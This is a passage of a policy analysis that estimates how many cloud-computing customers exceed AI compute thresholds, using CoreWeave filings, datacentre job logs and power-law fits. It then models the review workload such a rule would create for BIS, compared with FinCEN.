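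CoreWeave has disclosed only growth rates for its smaller customers. On the same earnings call, executives said that the number of customers who had spent more than $100 million in the previous 12 months had tripled. That sum buys 2.4 × 10^25 to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number started at two, the same as the number of customers above 10% of revenue in 2024, it rose to six. According to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*, the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew by nearly 150% in 2025. One million dollars buys roughly 2 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the number of CoreWeave customers near the EU's lower threshold grew to about 2.5 times its previous level in a year.

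### Why these customers differ from a list of training runs

Published estimates of training runs put at most one cloud customer, Anthropic, above 10^26 FLOP, and that rests on one speculative figure. Cloud bills and contracts put four above it. Microsoft isn't among the 13 developers with a known model above 10^25 FLOP, so a count of training runs misses it. Meta is among them, but it trained its known models on its own hardware. Its order from CoreWeave still makes it one of the largest cloud customers in the world.

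A customer can exceed an annual compute threshold by running a model, without training one. A chatbot with 70 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, would use 10^25 FLOP a year if 20 million people each had it process 10,000 tokens a day. About 800 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation perform that much computation, at a cost of $19 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 8,000.

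The number of users needed could be much lower in practice. Chips often run inference at low utilisation because they wait for data from memory while producing one token at a time. If the chatbot's owner achieves 10% utilisation but the cloud company assumes a default of 40%, the owner would appear to reach 10^25 FLOP with five million users. A popular consumer app could appear to reach that level, as could a bank that runs every document it receives through a language model.

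Some heavy users may be in fields far from AI development. Jane Street, a trading firm, expanded its business with CoreWeave in early 2026 and then invested $1 billion in the company, according to CoreWeave's second-quarter results (2026). Jane Street has no known model above 10^25 FLOP. Due diligence on a trading firm may be worthwhile for export control, since a foreign buyer could use a trading business as cover, but it would mostly be wasted effort if the rule is meant to identify who is training frontier models.

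Under a long contract, a customer also pays for reserved chips when they are idle. CoreWeave's filing mentions committed capacity that the company has the right to resell, in which case a second customer runs jobs on chips that the first one reserved. A threshold based on hours billed would therefore include some customers because of capacity they didn't use, which a threshold based on chip activity would avoid.

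Clouds that rent from other clouds cause a larger problem. Suppose Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave for $400 million and rents them to OpenAI at the same price. CoreWeave would report Microsoft as a customer at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and Microsoft would report OpenAI at the same amount. Adding up the reports would give two customers and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the computing that took place. CoreWeave would also have done its due diligence on Microsoft, which ran none of the jobs.

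A rule could exclude computing that a customer resells, but CoreWeave would then depend on Microsoft to report how much it resells. The public accounts do not separate the computing Microsoft rents for its own products from the computing it resells. If Microsoft resold nearly all of it, the lower bound would fall from four companies to three, counting only those that use the computing themselves.

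### What records of computing jobs add

Large clusters log every job's owner, length and hardware, and several companies have released such logs for research. The logs record use directly and include the small users that company filings leave out. Nearly every log comes from within a single organisation, so the "users" are employees or teams who share a budget and are not billed for their use. The logs are therefore an imperfect guide to cloud customers, but they are the best public evidence on how unevenly people use shared computers.

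Use was most concentrated in Google's logs. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analysed a month of jobs from May 2019 on eight clusters run by Borg, Google's system for assigning work to machines. The top 1% of jobs consumed more than 99% of the resources. The clusters ran Google's general workload, including web services that stay up for weeks, and the study measured processor and memory use, not the use of AI chips.

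In AI work too, a small share of jobs uses most of the computing time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers six months of records from Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre, where staff were developing language models on two clusters with 4,704 A100 chips in total. On one cluster, pretraining jobs made up 3.2% of jobs and took 94% of the chip time. On the other, they made up 0.9% of jobs and took 69.5% of the time. Evaluation jobs, which test a model, made up 92.9% of jobs on the first cluster and used 0.8% of its chip time.

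A provider looking for large training runs could therefore ignore almost every job and still see almost all of the computing. But one customer may run thousands of jobs, and a few giant jobs could belong to one customer or to twenty. The distribution of use among users is a better basis for counting customers.

*MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examined two months of work by more than 1,300 users on an Alibaba cluster with over 6,000 GPUs. The top 5% of users, about 65 people or teams, submitted 77% of the task instances, which are the separate pieces into which the system splits a job. This measures how much users submitted, not how much computing they used, and a user with many small tasks may use fewer chip-hours than one with a single large task.

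SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released records that include each user's GPU time. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers six months on four of its clusters. The top 5% of users took between 45% and 60% of the GPU time, which is highly concentrated, but far less so than for jobs at Google. Companies often limit how many chips each team can use at once, which would reduce the largest users' share. A cloud company has no reason to limit paying customers in the same way.

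*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs run over 75 days on a cluster where Microsoft's own teams trained models. Jobs that failed or that users stopped early took about 55% of the GPU time, though some of the stopped jobs had probably done what their owners wanted. Even so, a customer's bill can easily be double what its completed training runs would suggest, and a database of finished models leaves out the compute used by the other jobs.

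All these records predate the current scale of AI. At the A100's peak speed, the two Acme clusters together could reach about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the 2023 executive order's threshold for a single cluster. The records are evidence about the shape of the distribution of use across users, but they cannot show how many users exceed any given number of FLOP.

### A power law for models

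Counts at two thresholds can be turned into an estimate for a third by assuming a power law:

N(above x) is proportional to x^−a

N(above x) is the number of models, jobs or customers above the threshold x, and the exponent a determines how fast that number falls as the threshold rises. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten multiplies the count by 10^a, so the larger the exponent, the more cases a lower threshold adds.

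In spring 2025 Epoch knew of 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. The first number is 10.8 times the second over two factors of ten, so:

a = log10(324 / 30) / 2 ≈ 0.52

A threshold ten times lower would therefore have caught about 3.3 times as many models, which implies roughly 100 above 10^24 FLOP.

Extending the line upwards gives about nine models above 10^26 FLOP (30 / 3.3), but Epoch had found only two. If the expected number were nine and models appeared independently, the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than 1%, so the power law fails near the top of the range.

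One reason is that the counts are cumulative. By then, developers had been releasing models above 10^25 FLOP for two years, but Grok-3, the first on Epoch's list above 10^26 FLOP, was only a few months old. Another reason is that the largest training run was then less than five times the 10^26 threshold. A power law has no upper limit, so it also predicts models larger than anyone can yet afford to train.

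The lower end of the line is also doubtful, because Epoch's coverage is sparse there. If Epoch had found only half of the models above 10^23 FLOP, the exponent would be 0.67, and lowering the threshold tenfold would include 4.6 times as many models.

### Why customers may follow a steeper curve

Several differences between models and customers suggest a larger exponent for customers, because each means fewer customers at the top of the compute range or more at the bottom. The biggest developers release many models each, so counting developers instead of models lowers the count most at the top. Some of those developers own their chips and so wouldn't appear in a list of cloud customers. At the bottom, a customer counts even if it only adapts an existing model, runs inference or never announces anything.

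The sizes of ordinary companies suggest a similar figure. Robert Axtell (2001), in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, found that the number of American firms with more than a given number of employees follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.06. If spending on AI chips were proportional to company size, lowering the threshold tenfold would catch about eleven times as many customers.

SenseTime's records imply an even steeper curve, with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.4. The top 5% of users account for 45% to 60% of the total, and when the exponent a is above 1, the top fraction p of users accounts for a share of p^(1 − 1/a).

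However, a customer's total includes all its training runs, experiments and inference, and the largest developers do the most of each. This raises the largest totals relative to the rest, which lowers the exponent. Even at the higher price, Anthropic's spending in a single quarter was at least 16 times what its largest run on Epoch's list would have cost.

The choice of exponent changes the customer count little at high thresholds but greatly at low ones. The counts below assume 20 customers above 10^25 FLOP.

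| Exponent | Similar to | Above 10^25 | Above 10^24 | Above 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Models in spring 2025 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.7 | Jobs on Google's clusters | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.0 | American firms | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1.3 | Users at SenseTime | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

CoreWeave's accounts can be used to estimate a power-law exponent from actual customers. In the third quarter of 2026, two customers paid more than $366 million each, and the rest together paid $1,684 million. Under a power law with an exponent a below 1, customers below a cut-off c together pay N × c × a / (1 − a), where N is the number of customers above it. With N = 2 and c = $366 million, a total of $1,684 million gives an exponent of 0.70.

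The fitted curve replaces the wide ranges from the filing with single numbers. The annual figures assume that every customer keeps spending at its third-quarter rate.

| Threshold | CoreWeave customers at $2.74 | CoreWeave customers at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in a quarter | 3 | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a quarter | 16 | 9 |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 8 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 41 | 24 |

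These estimates deserve caution because they are fitted to two facts about one company. The same method applied to 2025 gives three or four customers who spent more than $100 million, while CoreWeave's remark about tripling suggests six, so the estimates may be somewhat low. The quarterly figure at 10^25 FLOP doesn't depend much on the exponent, because available revenue limits the number of customers. With an exponent of 1, about 20 customers account for all the revenue, and each spends more than $37 million.

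Below 10^25 FLOP, the fit is much less reliable. It implies that CoreWeave has several hundred or even a thousand customers using more than 10^23 FLOP a year, but a company that earns 98% of its revenue from advance contracts may not have that many. Small customers are more likely to rent from clouds that accept a credit card, such as Amazon's, and those companies don't publish the data needed to estimate the curve.

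## What the counts mean for enforcement workload

Each customer above a compute threshold creates work for a cloud company, which has to check the customer, and for a government agency, which has to read the company's report. The agency also has to make sure that cloud companies carry out their checks. A simple model of the yearly workload is:

provider hours = customers × hours per check

agency hours = reports × hours per review + providers × hours per audit

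The low case uses the times in the 2024 cloud proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS): 20 minutes for a provider to verify a customer, 20 minutes to report one, and 20 staff-hours for officials to review a notification. The staff numbers below assume each person works 2,000 hours a year. Leave and training would make the real numbers slightly higher.

The high case needs more guesswork. The survey of banks that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited gives team sizes and monthly volumes, but not hours per review. A team of 500 that completes 2,000 reviews a month spends about 40 staff-hours on each, so the high case assumes 40 hours for a provider's check. For the agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that each export enforcement officer handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. If the leads took no time,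 an officer would have 77 hours a year for each case, which the high case rounds to 80 hours per review.

Judging by BIS's other work, 20 hours seems a sensible low figure. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counts 218 employees in the division that reviews more than 30,000 export licence applications a year, or about 15 staff hours per application.

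The figure of 200 audit hours per provider per year is purely an assumption. The model uses 25 providers, the low end of BIS's 2024 range.

### From 10 customers to 10,000

| Customers | A threshold that could produce this number | Provider hours | Agency hours | Agency staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^26 FLOP of total use in a quarter | 7 to 400 | 5,200 to 5,800 | about 3 |
| 100 | 10^25 FLOP of total use in a year | 67 to 4,000 | 7,000 to 13,000 | 4 to 7 |
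| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP of total use in a year | 670 to 40,000 | 25,000 to 85,000 | 13 to 43 |
| 10,000 | 10^23 FLOP of total use in a year | 6,700 to 400,000 | 205,000 to 805,000 | 103 to 403 |

The thresholds in the table are rough. CoreWeave alone probably has 24 to 41 customers that use more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, so 100 for the whole industry is plausible and may be low. The two rows below the 100-customer row assume that lowering the threshold tenfold covers ten times as many customers, as it would if cloud spending were distributed like the sizes of American firms. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The count at 10^23 FLOP would be 2,500 with an exponent of 0.7 and 40,000 with an exponent of 1.3. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a single training run belongs in the first row, because published estimates put only three to seven cloud customers above it.

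With 10 or even 100 customers, a handful of staff could do all of the agency's work, and they would spend much of their time auditing providers. The workload becomes serious somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 customers. In the high case, 1,000 customers would require about as many staff as the EU AI Office has in its AI Safety unit.

Providers could handle the work more easily. Even 400,000 hours, split evenly among 25 companies, would require only eight full-time staff at each, though the largest clouds would do most of the checks. A 40-hour check would cost $4,720 at the $118 an hour that BIS used for a manager. That is 2.5% of what a customer pays for 10^23 FLOP on H100s at the October transaction price, but only 0.025% of what a customer pays for 10^25 FLOP.

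### The staff BIS has now

In July, the head of BIS testified that its export enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026, and he asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million for the following year (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit's funding had already grown from $87 million in fiscal 2025 (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Congress seems willing to pay for most of the expansion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill includes $414.2 million for BIS as a whole, compared with the $450 million the administration requested, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

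Reviewing 1,000 cloud customers would occupy 4% to 14% of the 299 positions. Reviewing 10,000 would occupy at least a third of them and, in the high case, would require more people than the entire unit has. Kessler told Congress that the unit's staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

They may also have some cloud work already. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule that covers certain foreign data centre activities involving remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

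Licensing gives an idea of how long a review could take. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days each on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. If a review of a cloud customer took as long, a 90-day training run that began on the day the customer was reported would be more than two-thirds finished before officials reached a view. Making customers wait for approval would avoid this but would delay every honest customer by about two months.

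Nearly all of the slowdown from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days came before the change of administration, since BIS's annual report gives 60 days for 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren blames the delays on BIS's current leadership. In a July 2026 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, she compares the 38 and 62 days and cites the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20% of its staff. That percentage covers the whole department, of which BIS is a small part.

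### Why FinCEN can take in 29 million reports

Egan and Heim compared their proposal with the bank rules that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. FinCEN is the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions. They cited the 2024 federal budget, which listed $229 million and 350 staff for FinCEN. FinCEN never reached that size, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

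| | Staff | Annual appropriation | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in Egan and Heim, for fiscal 2024 | 350 | $229 million | – |
| Fiscal 2024, actual | 271 | $190 million | about 27.5 million |
| Fiscal 2025, actual | 259 | $190 million | nearly 29 million |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 273 | $185 million | – |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | 314 | $210 million | – |

FinCEN may have fewer staff than its 2026 budget allows. *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission*, an opinion piece in American Banker, puts the number at 244 employees in November 2025.

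Based on 2025 figures, FinCEN has about 64 seconds of staff time for each report, even if its employees do nothing else. Suspicious activity reports made up 4.8 million of the total. If FinCEN spent 20 hours on each of those, the time BIS allowed for a notification, it would need 48,000 people.

FinCEN copes with the volume of reports because its staff don't read most of them. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches that year, including automated queries from other agencies' systems, while FinCEN wrote about 540 analytical reports. Users usually have a suspect before they search. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found a report on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began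 with a report.

A cloud scheme couldn't easily work like this. Police forces have departments for fraud and drug trafficking that have reasons to search bank records, but Egan and Heim point out that no comparable organisations police access to cloud computing. They also want the scheme to warn the government about worrying AI development, which requires someone to read the reports. A database might be enough for export control, where an investigator could look up a company that another agency had flagged.

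FinCEN also supervises about 335,000 institutions and other filers, far more than BIS would, and relies partly on other agencies to inspect them. In a recent operation against more than 100 money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border, it referred dozens to the IRS for examination. BIS would have no such agency to examine cloud companies, so it would need more staff per provider than FinCEN's staff numbers suggest.

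FinCEN's budget, on the other hand, would overstate the cost of a small scheme. Only a third of its spending in fiscal 2025 went to pay and benefits, and much of the rest went to contractors, equipment and services from other agencies. An agency that received 1,000 reports a year could keep them in an ordinary filing system.

The comparison with FinCEN is weakest on the burden on private companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, more than 200 times FinCEN's appropriation. Banks check very many customers, and the government reads little of what they send. In the model for cloud customers, the agency works more hours than the providers in every row, because an official reviews every report. A cloud regulator that came to resemble FinCEN would probably have done so because the threshold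 was so low that officials had stopped reading most reports.

### What increases the load most

The model so far assumes one report and one review per customer each year. The next table starts with 100 firms whose training runs exceed the threshold, uses the 20-hour review, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reports a year | Providers to audit | Agency hours | Agency staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
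| Starting case | 100 | 25 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Growth brings in four times as many firms | 400 | 25 | 13,000 | 6.5 |
| Counting inference triples the number of firms | 300 | 25 | 11,000 | 5.5 |
| Each firm exceeds the threshold at three providers | 300 | 25 | 11,000 | 5.5 |
| Officials review every firm quarterly | 400 | 25 | 13,000 | 6.5 |
| 100 resellers join, each also a customer above the threshold | 200 | 125 | 29,000 | 14.5 |
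| All five changes | 14,800 | 125 | 321,000 | 160.5 |

The fourfold growth matches Epoch AI's median forecast for growth in the number of new models above 10^26 FLOP between 2026 and 2029. The number of customers above the threshold could grow faster. If every customer's use grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the computing power of newly sold AI chips, 7 to 16 times as many customers would exceed a fixed threshold after three years, for exponents of 0.7 to 1.

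Tripling the count to allow for inference is deliberately cautious, since the number of customers above 10^25 FLOP by total use at CoreWeave alone is probably several times the industry-wide estimate based on training runs. Some of that difference comes from experiments and resale rather than inference. Egan and Heim left inference outside the scope of their proposal, but a provider that adds up chip-hours will include it unless someone separates it out.

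Resellers have the largest effect on workload because they are both customers and providers. Their supplier reports them, they report their own customers, and the agency has to audit them. The size of the effect depends on the assumed 200 hours per audit. With 40-hour audits, 100 resellers would add about as much work as fourfold growth or quarterly reviews. But if the agency spent 200 hours auditing each of the 1,837 providers in BIS's high estimate, the audits alone would take 184 staff.

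The changes to the number of reports compound. If the number of firms quadruples, then triples again to account for inference, and each firm uses three providers, there would be 3,600 reports. Adding the 100 resellers brings the total to 3,700, and quarterly reviews raise it to 14,800. That workload would require 160 staff, more than half of BIS's present enforcement unit, although no single change seemed alarming.

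### More reviews of the same firms

Two of the five changes, renting from several providers and quarterly reviews, can increase the workload even if no new firm crosses the threshold. Suppose the same 20 firms are above it in 2027 and 2030. In 2027, each rents from one provider and gets one review a year, so officials spend 400 hours on reviews. By 2030, each rents from four providers, and BIS reviews each account every quarter. Officials then spend 6,400 hours on 320 reviews a year, although the number of regulated firms has not changed.

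Leading AI developers already rent from several clouds, so the second half of this example is plausible. A single provider may also have to check the same customer more than once. Egan and Heim suggest that providers watch for contract changes that bring a customer over the threshold, purchases beyond a project's stated scope, and patterns of use that don't fit its stated purpose. Each could trigger a new check. One of CoreWeave's customers had signed six contracts by late 2025, so a rule requiring a review of every contract would have meant six reviews of that company.

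Fines can also raise the number of reports. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules began, regulators didn't enforce them and banks often ignored them. Egan and Heim describe how a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reporting. A cloud company that saw a competitor fined would probably start reporting doubtful cases too, such as a customer at 80% of the threshold. The agency would then have to read these reports, even though most of them wouldn't matter.

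### What the agency could do about it

The table compares the workload of the main responses against a common baseline of 1,000 customers above 10^24 FLOP a year, one 20-hour review of each, and 25 providers. This baseline requires 25,000 agency hours.

| Response | Reviews a year | Agency hours | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 7,000 | Customers can spend $19 million a year without a check, up from $1.9 million |
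| Exempt firms after one review, with 200 new firms a year | 200 | 9,000 | Officials miss later changes in ownership or use |
| Use outside auditors and have officials review the riskiest tenth | 100 | 7,000 | Cloud companies pay for the auditors, who may want to please them |
| Add staff | 1,000 | 25,000 | $3 million to $6 million a year |

Raising the threshold saves the most work when the threshold is low. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP removes 9,000 reviews and reduces the staff needed by 90. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 removes perhaps 90 reviews and reduces the staff needed by less than one person. Workload is therefore a poor reason to raise a threshold that is already at 10^25, and an agency that wants to see more of the industry can leave it there with little extra work.

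A relative threshold would stop growth from overwhelming the agency, but one tied to the largest training run could rise too fast and leave too few customers above it. If the threshold rose fivefold a year while customers' use grew 2.5-fold, the number of customers above it would halve each year at an exponent of 1, falling from 1,000 to 125 in three years. Tying the threshold to the total supply of computing power would keep the count steadier. In either case, providers would have to screen their customers again each time the threshold changed.

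**Exempting known firms** could reduce the workload because a few large customers could account for so many repeat reviews. This would suit export control better than monitoring frontier AI, since the exempt firms would include the developers whose training matters most. Even for export control, a firm being well known is weak evidence that it follows the rules. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a well-known American server maker, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged use of non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A safer exemption would lapse when a firm changed owners, entered a new country or, for example, doubled its use.

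Avellar and Grunewald suggest using outside auditors because BIS has limited resources for the volume of controlled goods in circulation. In their plan for checking chip buyers, companies upload standard reports, software compares these with licences and shipping records, and officials read the high-risk cases. The same arrangement could work for cloud customers. How much work this would save officials depends on how many cases count as high-risk, and the table's one-tenth share is only an illustration. BIS would also have to supervise the auditors and accredit them, which it has no system for yet.

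**Adding staff** is cheap for 1,000 customers. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), BIS requested nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. That is about $485,000 each. FinCEN requested $1 million for four analysts in its latest budget, or $250,000 each, which may be closer to the cost of staff who review files at a desk. With the same range of salaries and overheads, staff for 10,000 customers would cost $26 million in the low case and up to $195 million in the high case. The high figure is more than the export enforcement unit's whole budget for 2026.

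However, more funding doesn't quickly produce more staff. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS went from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, an average of about 17 more a year, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. Kessler's request would add 370 enforcement positions in one year, and a new cloud scheme would need staff from the same pool of recruits.

The agency could also merge reports about the same firm, which would keep every customer under review. In the case with all five changes, keeping one file per firm would cut the quarterly reviews from 14,800 to 5,200 a year and reduce the staff needed by 96. BIS could merge the reports itself if each one included the firm's tax number and the name of its parent company.

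Firms that stay below the threshold at each provider are harder to find, because no provider would report them. Cloud companies would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. Banks can already share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4%, mentioned that sharing. There are 25 large cloud providers, compared with thousands of banks, so a regulator could require every provider to take part.
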